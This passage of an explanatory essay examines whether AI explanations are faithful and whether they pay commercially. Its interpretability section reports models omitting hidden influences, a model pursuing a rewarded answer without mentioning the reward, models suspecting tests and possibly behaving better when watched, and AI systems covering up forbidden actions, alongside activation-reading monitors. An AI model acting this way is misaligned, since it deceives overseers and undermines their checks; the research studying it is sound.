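This test is very useful because the researchers know one cause of the answer, having put it there themselves. Nobody knows this about an ordinary loan decision. But both models date from early 2025, and newer ones are swayed by such hints less often, so there are fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores a professor's opinion might also still leave other influences out of its explanations.

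### Explanations that help predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, designed a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's stated reason for refusing someone is their debt, the observer should expect a different answer for a similar person who owes much less.

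They asked 18 language models to make and explain yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whether a person in old census records earns more than $50,000. For each case, they picked another real case from the same dataset that differed from it in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases from seven datasets.

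The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. A negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The explanations helped most with predicting diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit (6%).

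In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle cannot explain both choices, and the sex of the victims evidently mattered.

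This was unusual. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant facts, and were not trying to hide a social bias. Some errors also came from the models' inconsistent answers. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations.

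Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example). The gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which left roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the drop, which is evidence that models have information about their own decisions that other models lack. But most of the gain did not require such information. It could come from general knowledge of what matters in heart disease or employment, which different models share and probably use in similar ways.

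The observers were also language models, so the experiment is not evidence that people would make better predictions or decisions.

### Why both results can be true

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and our applicant's file contains a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. The model would have approved the loan without the note, but with the note it refuses and gives the applicant's heavy debt and late payments as the reasons.

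This explanation fails the test by Chen and colleagues because it leaves out the note that changed the decision. It might still do well in the test by Mayne and colleagues. If debt also affects the model's decisions, an observer who reads the explanation will better predict the outcomes for applicants who owe less. The observer would be wrong about what happens when someone removes the note, but the test by Mayne and colleagues would miss this error because it draws its comparison cases from ordinary records, which contain no such notes.

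So a model can describe the usual reasons for its decisions fairly well and still omit an unusual influence. The percentages from the two tests measure different things, and neither is the share of explanations that are true. A gain of 37% leaves most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected, and a model that never mentions a hint may still describe its other reasons accurately.

In the addition example, someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other two-digit sums, as long as Claude gets them right, because both methods give the same totals. So an explanation can lead to good predictions even if it describes the wrong mechanism. This may not matter to an applicant who only wants to know what would happen if they had less debt, but a developer who has to find out why the model sometimes fails needs to know the actual mechanism.

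The omitted note is the most worrying case for a regulator. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they measured average performance in a setting where the models had no obvious reason to mislead. They also acknowledge that safety-critical uses may need guarantees about the worst case. For example, a lender could not defend a secret rule against one group of applicants by showing that its explanations are usually informative.

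### Putting activations into words

Since a model's own account can leave things out, researchers have looked for ways to read its activations. Labelling units and drawing diagrams take a lot of work, so several groups have trained language models to turn activations into English.

This is difficult because training normally requires examples with known right answers, and nobody knows what most activations mean. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses questions that researchers can answer from other information. They take a language model's activations at one point in a text it is reading and insert them into a second model's prompt, along with a question. The question might be about the words just before that point, or about the instructions the first model had received. The second model learns to answer from the activations, and researchers can then ask it about things they don't know. *Training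 Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gets its right answers from existing interpretability methods and trains a language model to produce the same explanations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without right answers. Their system at Anthropic uses two modified copies of the model under study:

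1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short passages describing it.
2. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to recreate the original list of numbers.
3. A program measures how far the recreated activation is from the original. Training then rewards the verbaliser for text that led to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

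$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is a perfect match. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is much like the test in which a second language model reads a loan story and recovers the rank and sign of each factor. In both, a reader that cannot see the numbers tries to recover them from the prose. Neither test rules out false statements, because a text can contain them and still carry enough information to recover the numbers.

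The training objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable, and without preparation the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They admit that this prompt "leads the witness". The verbaliser was thus first trained on plausible guesses, much like the stories that GPT-4 wrote about SHAP values, and only the later training tied its text to the activations.

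### Checking what the verbaliser writes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the text in several ways besides reconstruction, including looking for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt contained any good evidence of this. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

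They could also edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's text did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in that text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 became much more likely to give an odd number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

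One use of the method is to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but does not write this down. This matters because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. The verbaliser's text referred to being tested in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's own writing never mentioned it. The verbaliser's text also referred to being tested in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rates rose and fell as expected when the researchers changed the relevant activations, and fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic. But nobody can observe what the model "believes", so the figures are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how suspicious the model was.

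### How the text goes wrong

The verbaliser often makes things up. When a text mentioned a Korean dynasty's historical records, for example, it might name a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general statements about the topic were more reliable than names and quotations, and that statements repeated at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to reveal individual errors. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

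The researchers could count these errors because they had the original text for comparison. They had no such record for statements about what the model was "thinking", the statements people most want to rely on. The verbaliser is itself a black box, and its output could include inferences that it drew from an activation but the model never made.

The verbaliser may mostly summarise the text the model is reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence from a researcher named Anurin, who studied the versions available for open models. Text written by one model's verbaliser remained useful to another model's reconstructor, although roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from the main training was lost. Text describing something peculiar to the first model should have been of little use to the second model's reconstructor. Anurin concluded that these verbalisers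 largely summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a control that can show whether a verbaliser draws on the activations or only rewrites the message. It gives the same message to several copies of a language model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. If the verbaliser only rewrote the message, it would produce the same description for every copy. If it names each copy's secret word before any hints appear, that information must have come from the activations.

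*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that even a description based on the activations may identify them without explaining much. For example, "a loan applicant with several late payments" might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, but it would not tell anyone whether the late payments counted against the applicant.

Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A verbaliser gets no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

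The verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, and a model produces activations at every token it reads or writes. For texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, the researchers could examine only selected passages.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

These tools have begun to change what interpretability researchers work on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

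One reason is that researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and more practical to turn its activations into text. Another is that written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators need to know what led the model to act. Like the applicant, they want an explanation of one particular decision.

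Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the error rates above. A monitor that directs investigators to a suspicious conversation can be useful even if half the details in its description are wrong, because the investigators can then look for other evidence. An applicant who receives a letter usually has no way to look for other evidence.

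### Where the two kinds of work meet

Narrative explanation and interpretability research now both use language models to describe numbers in prose. Narrative explanation takes its numbers from SHAP or a similar method, while interpretability research takes them from inside the model being studied. In both cases, fluent prose can contain claims that the numbers don't support, so someone still has to check it against the system being explained.

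Interpretability researchers may be able to check claims that the outside methods cannot test, such as the remark to a German Credit applicant that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion". If the lender used a language model, researchers could look for internal activity that represents a shortage of savings, suppress it, and see whether the low balance still led to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues did this with preeclampsia. If the refusal stood, the lender would have good reason to remove the phrase from the letter.

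That experiment would take expert work for each kind of claim, and it might fail, as the tracing did for most prompts. It also wouldn't help with many of the models lenders use today. A collection of a thousand decision trees has thresholds for the account balance and other features, but no internal representation of a financial cushion to suppress.

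## Do explanations pay for the companies that use and sell them?

Sellers of explanations mainly claim that explanations persuade staff to use AI tools, improve staff decisions, reveal faults in models, satisfy regulators and win customers' trust. Each claim needs its own evidence, since staff can use a tool more without making better decisions, and a bank can meet its legal duties with a letter that its customers hate. The evidence that explanations help find faults is reasonably good, but the evidence that they increase sales is much weaker, because the best-known test measured the effect of predictions and explanations together.

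### The sellers' case

Hammond (2017), then chief scientist of Narrative Science, made an early version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*. Hammond writes that users will struggle to trust systems they don't understand, and that without trust the adoption of AI "will stall". The essay's main rule is that nobody should deploy a system whose reasoning they cannot explain. Hammond makes an exception where little is at stake, such as tagging faces in photographs, but not for mortgage applications. If a lender can't explain its system's reasoning, it has no useful answer for an applicant who questions a refusal, even if the system is accurate.

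Hammond distinguishes three levels of ability, from best to worst:

- Explain and consider: the system explains how it reached its decision and what the alternatives were, and it can answer "What about X?" If it reports that a supplier may be committing fraud, it lists the features behind the alert and explains why each one indicates fraud. Users can also give it facts that it didn't have and see what difference they make.
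- Articulate: users cannot change anything, but the system picks out the relevant features and describes how they fit together, instead of listing ten thousand pieces of evidence.
- Audit: the system keeps a trace of its logic that analysts can inspect afterwards, even if users never see it.

Hammond admits to a "substantial stake" in a company that sells machine-written explanations, but says that his belief in transparency led to the business. That may well be true, but his essay's evidence that AI adoption will stall consists of conversations with technology executives, talks by academics and a call for research proposals from DARPA. Later events don't fit the warning very well. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* describes a surge throughout 2024 in the number of companies adopting AI, including generative AI, which is among the hardest kinds to explain. In McKinsey's research, 91% of respondents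 doubted that their organisations were "very prepared" to introduce the technology safely, so many companies apparently adopted it despite their doubts.

McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has a stake in the question too. Its earlier article, *Why businesses need explainable AI*, makes most of the same claims as Hammond and adds one about strategy: a company that knows why customers are likely to leave can do more about it than one that only knows they are likely to leave. It also reports that companies that attribute at least 20% of their operating profit to AI are more likely than others to follow practices that make AI explainable, and that companies that establish "digital trust", partly through explainable AI, are more likely to see revenue and operating profit grow by 10% or more a year.

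Both are correlations. A company that already makes a lot of money from AI can afford a governance committee and specialist staff, so the profits may have paid for the explanations. McKinsey also warns that some tools infer the relevant factors only from a system's output. If they get the causes wrong, users may trust the system more than they should. This qualifies the claim about trust, because an inaccurate explanation can produce the same trust as an accurate one.

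### LinkedIn's 8%

The best-known commercial result comes from an April 2022 Reuters story, which the Cyprus Mail ran as *AI is explaining itself to humans and its paying off* (2022). According to the story, LinkedIn increased subscription revenue by 8% after giving its sales staff software that predicts which clients may cancel and explains its predictions. The explanations came from CrystalCandle, the template system that writes sentences about a customer. LinkedIn called the benefit sizeable but would not give a dollar figure.

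*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes the A/B test that evidently produced this figure. The software estimates whether each customer will spend more or less with LinkedIn in the next renewal cycle. LinkedIn grouped customers by size, region and market segment, then randomly divided each salesperson's customers into two halves. The salesperson saw scores with explanations for one half and no scores for the other, where they relied on their own knowledge as before. The test ran for six months with about 4,500 customers in each group. Among sales staff who opened the tool at least once, renewals were 8.08% better for the customers with scores.

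Each salesperson handled customers in both groups, so differences in talent between salespeople cannot account for the result. But the 8.08% is the combined effect of the predictions and the explanations, and the predictions alone might have produced all of it. To separate the two effects, LinkedIn would have needed a third group of customers for whom staff saw only the score.

Reuters reports that LinkedIn introduced the scores without explanations in 2020, and that sales staff were not fully convinced. They were unsure how to change their approach, especially when a client was about as likely to cancel as to stay. In a focus group, staff told Jena and colleagues that they needed the reasons behind a score and wanted to check those reasons against what they knew about the customer. This supports the claim that explanations help with adoption, but neither account gives a figure for the increase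 in use of the scores or in sales once staff had explanations.

The 8.08% is also based on the average of each customer's ratio of actual to expected renewal bookings, not on total revenue, so a small customer counts as much as a large one. If LinkedIn expected $1,000 from one customer and got $2,000, and expected $100,000 from another and got exactly that, the average ratio would be 1.5, or 50% above target, although total bookings would be only about 1% above it. The difference in total bookings could therefore be larger or smaller than 8%, and the published result has no margin of error.

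Another difficulty is that sales staff have limited time. If a salesperson spends two extra hours on a customer with an encouraging score, those hours may come from a customer with no score. That would improve results for the first customer at the expense of the second, so the gap between the groups would exaggerate LinkedIn's overall gain. Jena and colleagues acknowledge a related placebo effect, since staff knew which customers had scores. They considered showing made-up scores for the control group, but thought this would be unfair to staff, whose pay can depend on their sales.

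Reuters describes a customer that the AI rated as likely to upgrade because it had grown by 240 workers and job candidates had become 146% more responsive, but *Unlocking Sales Growth* gives the same numbers in an example that the researchers label as mocked up. Their version also lists 113 departures among the facts "driving" the likely upgrade, without showing whether the departures raised or lowered the score. A salesperson could read them as vacancies to fill or as a sign of trouble.

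In a later study, Jena and colleagues compared 280 salespeople who went from occasional to regular use of the tool with 596 similar colleagues who remained occasional users. The regular users had 20.4% better renewals. Everyone had access to the tool by then, so the researchers could not assign people at random. They matched the groups on factors such as region, account size and length of service, and checked that the groups had performed about equally well beforehand. But a salesperson who becomes more ambitious may both open the tool more often and make more calls. Both groups also saw scores with explanations, so this study doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the scores either.

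### Earlier results for CrystalCandle

LinkedIn had already tested CrystalCandle on two products, job slots and licences for its recruiting software. For a random half of each salesperson's customers, the system sent alerts about likely purchases, with explanations. For the others it sent none. Yang and colleagues report these results after three months:

| | With alerts | Without alerts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
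| Job slots: sales opportunities that succeeded | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job slots: average spend per customer | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
| Recruiting licences: sales opportunities that succeeded | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
| Recruiting licences: average spend per customer | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

All four differences favour the alerts, but none is significant at the usual 5% level. The ninefold difference in spending on recruiting licences comes from very few sales during the hiring freezes of the COVID-19 pandemic, and its standard error is over $14,000. The figures for spending on job slots seem inconsistent, because the standard errors printed beside them are less than $5,000 each, which would normally give a *p*-value far below the reported 0.074. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the researchers used a test they don't describe.

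LinkedIn's sales staff did click on CrystalCandle alerts significantly more often than on older alerts. Staff selling training products clicked on 5.9% of CrystalCandle alerts and 2.4% of older ones, and staff selling recruiting products clicked on 2.3% and 1.7%. The older alerts used simple rules, such as flagging a customer whose views per job had risen by more than 10%. CrystalCandle alerts had different predictions as well as different text, so better predictions could explain the extra clicks. LinkedIn also asked sales staff to rate how helpful the recommendations were, from 1 ("not helpful at all") to 5 ("couldn't do my job without them"). Ten people answered, and the average was 3.5.

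These results suggest that CrystalCandle was worth having. But they are poor evidence that its explanations were worth the work of writing templates, because every comparison changed the predictions as well as the explanations.

### Experiments that vary the explanation

Netflix has since run a far larger test in which the control group got no explanations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members on the company's mobile app. Some saw short texts, written by a language model, comparing a recommended title with something they had watched. One example describes a holiday romance as "much like *My Secret Santa*".

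With the texts, members' viewing shifted by 0.2% towards titles they hadn't watched before, and the number of sessions in which someone found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both results were statistically significant. If people had previously played something in 500 of every 1,000 sessions, they would now do so in 501.5. Kong and colleagues consider changes of this size meaningful at Netflix's scale. The texts cost only a few thousand dollars a week to generate and check. Kong and colleagues don't report any effect on subscriptions or revenue, and the test didn't measure trust directly, although building trust was one of the aims.

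The texts are also a weak form of explanation. The system writes them for each title, not for each member, and another model then picks the one that best suits the member, so the text cannot record why the recommender chose that title for that person. The texts also describe the film, and the control group saw no such description. A good description alone may therefore account for some or all of the benefit.

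Netflix checked every text with three language models, each applying its own criterion. If a text failed, the writer was told why and could try again up to three times before the system discarded the text. Human raters checked about 300 texts a week to see whether the models' judgments still matched people's. Kong and colleagues don't disclose the exact criteria, but they say each text must be accurate, specific to the title and free of offensive content. A text can meet these requirements without giving the real reason the recommender chose the film.

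An experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects, is a better guide to staff decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 228 people screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with narrative explanations. LinkedIn's test had no group that saw recommendations without explanations. UMass Amherst's seminar announcement, *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?*, adds that 72 of the evaluators were experts and that the 228 together made 3,002 assessments of real entries to a 2024 health equity competition.

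*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations improved decisions when given alone, but not when accompanied by narratives. People who read the narratives followed the model more often, particularly when it recommended rejecting a proposal, so they rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should have gone forward. The researchers concluded that people had relied on persuasive text instead of doing their own checks. The panel's opinion was the standard the competition had to meet, though it doesn't prove that a project would have succeeded. For a company in this position, the explanations would have increased adoption while removing the tool's benefit.

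Explanations can also fail to increase adoption. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees at a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. They had help from either a model they could understand or one they could not, and the two models performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, those with the model they could not understand followed it more often and made better decisions. McKinsey argues the opposite about sales staff, saying they are more likely to trust their gut than an AI application whose suggestions come from a black box.

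Interviews with 14 people at the company suggested two reasons. Employees overruled the readable model because they thought they could see its mistakes, but they overestimated their understanding of the situation. They may also have trusted the other model because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. If so, a company could encourage adoption by involving its staff early, without writing any explanations. The experiment compared two types of model, so adding a written explanation to one of them might still have helped.

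Smaller studies suggest why explanations sell well even when they have little effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who tried a prototype welcomed its explanations and looked at them. Those who found the system easier to understand also trusted it more. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the system's advice or how confident they were in their decisions.

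*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources managers rated a recruiting dashboard first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. Ratings rose with all three, mainly among managers who already knew a fair amount about AI. Familiarity with the dashboard may have contributed, since the explanations always came second. Explanations could help a software company sell its dashboard to such managers, whether or not the explanations lead to better hiring.

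The clearest case of explanations improving work remains the Siemens factory, where heatmaps helped workers find faulty circuit boards. A manufacturer could put a price on each defect that workers would have missed without the heatmaps.

### Finding faults and satisfying regulators

Developers have used explanations to find serious faults, such as a text classifier that relied on the word "Posting" and a pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. McKinsey reports that a car insurer used SHAP values to discover that certain combinations of driver and vehicle carried a higher risk, then changed its risk models and significantly improved their performance. McKinsey doesn't name the insurer or give any figures, but the claim is plausible because a developer who finds a suspicious pattern can change the model and measure whether its predictions improve. This benefit doesn't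 depend on persuading anyone, and developers can get it from charts, so it hardly needs narrative prose.

A company also has to want to know about the fault. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's estimates of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, people became more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these covered only financial factors, or when the borrower's race and sex were hidden.

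So people seem to have avoided explanations that might force them to choose between their bonus and their conscience. A bank that pays its loan officers this way could buy an excellent explanation tool that nobody uses. In another experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when they would have complemented what people knew and improved their decisions. Demand for explanations, whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether they work.

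Regulation creates demand more reliably. Lenders in the United States have to give reasons for refusing credit, and European law gives people rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. McKinsey mentions a bulletin from California's insurance department that requires insurers to explain adverse actions based on complex algorithms. For these companies, an explanation can pay for itself by preventing a fine or a lawsuit, even if no customer reads it. But this favors the cheapest explanation that complies with the law, which may be a plain template letter. A language model could increase the legal risk by adding reasons that played no part in the decision.

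### What became of Narrative Science

Besides portfolio reports, Narrative Science offered banks software for writing compliance documents and reports on branch performance, according to American Banker's *Narrative Science applies AI to suspicious activity reports*. In 2019 the company replaced Quill as its main product with Lexio, which connected to a business's data and wrote stories about it. Doug Henschen, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Tableau completes acquisition of Narrative Science*, thought Quill had come under cost pressure because many other companies had added simple text generation to their products.

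Salesforce completed its purchase of Narrative Science in December 2021 for an undisclosed price, merged the company into Tableau, its data analysis business, and stopped selling its products separately. Tableau's announcement, *Bringing insights to the masses* (2021), quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2025 data stories would be the most widespread way of consuming analytics and software would write 75% of them. TechTarget's *Tableau adding new storytelling tool to analytics platform* (2022) reports that Tableau presented a storytelling feature based on the acquisition in 2022.

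Tableau retired that feature, Data Stories, in January 2025, the year in which Gartner had predicted that data stories would triumph. The feature used rules and templates, with no language model. Tableau cited advances in natural language technology and pointed users to a newer product, Tableau Pulse. Language models had made prose about data much cheaper to produce, so a library of templates was no longer much of an advantage. The retirement doesn't mean that customers had stopped wanting such prose.

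This suggests that fluent writing is hard to charge for, but it doesn't settle whether explaining automated decisions pays, because the company mainly described data about the world. Any bank can now get a fluent paragraph about a refused loan for a fraction of a cent, but checking whether the paragraph is true still takes access to the model and somebody's time.

Some newer companies sell tools for investigating models instead of written explanations. Goodfire, an American company founded in 2024, started with a platform called Ember, which let developers see which internal units of a language model were active and strengthen or weaken them. Its customers build or adapt models, so it has little to offer a refused applicant directly. A developer can check part of what such a company promises by weakening a unit and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Finding out whether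 the tools save the developer money would take the same kind of controlled comparison that LinkedIn's explanations needed.

### Testing instead of explaining

Some researchers doubt that companies need explanations. In the Reuters story about LinkedIn, Fei-Fei Li, then co-director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, points out that people use Tylenol and Google Maps without clearly understanding how they work. Rigorous testing and monitoring have removed most doubts about whether they work. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, argues that people could judge an AI system fair overall even if they cannot understand its individual decisions. Cyprus Mail also reports warnings that explanations may give people a false sense of security, or lead designers to accept less accurate predictions.

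Testing is the better way to answer many questions about a model, such as whether it treats women and men alike when their finances are the same. But the comparison with medicines works less well for refused loans. In a drug trial, researchers observe how patients fare without the drug. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

A model can also be fair overall and still be wrong about one person. If a clerical error has added a late payment to our applicant's file, averages across applicants won't show it. The applicant has no reason to check the late payments on file unless they know that those payments affected the decision.

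LinkedIn replied that nobody can evaluate an algorithm's integrity without understanding its thinking. The pneumonia model supports this point. In past records, patients with asthma really had died less often, so testing the model's accuracy on those records would not have revealed the problem. Doctors noticed it because they could read the model. However, LinkedIn's own tool, CrystalCandle, might not have helped them, because its sentences report facts about a case without indicating whether each fact raised or lowered the score. A doctor would have read that the patient had a history of asthma and found nothing odd.

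LinkedIn also suggested using tools like CrystalCandle in medicine and lending. LinkedIn started in sales, where a bad explanation wastes a phone call at worst. Success there is weak evidence that such tools would work when the person reading the explanation is the one the decision harms.

### Fairwashing

In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described "fairwashing", a way for companies to abuse explanations. A company with an unfair black-box model can search through many simple sets of rules for one that agrees with the model in most cases but looks fairer. It can then present those rules as the explanation. The researchers used data on income and criminal records to show that this search can succeed.

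Here is an invented example of how this could work in lending. Suppose a bank's model refuses 400 out of 1,000 women and 250 out of 1,000 men. The bank finds a short list of rules that agrees with the model for 92.5% of applicants. In the other 150 cases, the rules would approve 75 women the model refused and refuse 75 men it approved. The rules therefore refuse 325 women and 325 men, so the explanation hides the gap of 15 percentage points in the bank's actual decisions.

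The bank could truthfully advertise an explanation that is "over 90% faithful". Slack and colleagues had to build a deceptive model to fool LIME and SHAP, but the bank only has to choose among explanations of the model it already has. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, if its analysts try several sets of rules and the legal department prefers the one that looks best.

A regulator can detect this trick by counting the bank's real decisions, without using the explanation. This supports Li's and Roy's approach. An applicant doesn't have those statistics and would see only a reasonable set of rules that apply equally to everyone.

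### What sellers promise and what others can verify

Sellers use "transparency" for several things that are not equally easy to check. Hammond's levels are a useful example because they cover most of what companies offer:

| Promise | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps a record that people can audit | Run the stored model on the stored file and see whether it gives the same output | Whether anybody can understand the record |
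| It identifies the facts that mattered | Change those facts and run the model again | How to divide the credit between facts that work together |
| It can answer "What about X?" | Run the model with X changed | What would happen if X is a fact that the model doesn't use |
| It explains why each fact indicates fraud or default | Study cases in the world outside the model | Whether that reason had anything to do with the output |

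Hammond ranks an audit lowest and a full conversation highest, which makes sense for the user. The order is almost reversed for someone who has to verify the claims, because an audit trail can be exact, while the reasons that make an explanation satisfying are the hardest to test.

How much this matters depends on whom a false explanation hurts. If CrystalCandle misleads a salesperson, LinkedIn may lose a sale, so it has a reason to find and correct the error. Netflix has a similar reason to describe films accurately, since a disappointed member may stop trusting its texts. In both cases the company wants the reader to make a good choice, at least as long as that choice also brings in money.

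By contrast, a bank that sends a refusal letter has already made its decision, and complaints take up staff time. It might test two letters on randomly chosen applicants and keep the one that leads to fewer complaints. One letter lists the dates of the late payments that counted against the applicant, and some applicants write back to dispute a date. The other says that the bank carefully considered the applicant's "overall financial position", and hardly anybody replies. The A/B test would be sound, and the bank would keep the second letter. To see what it had lost, it would also have to count the errors that applicants found in their files.
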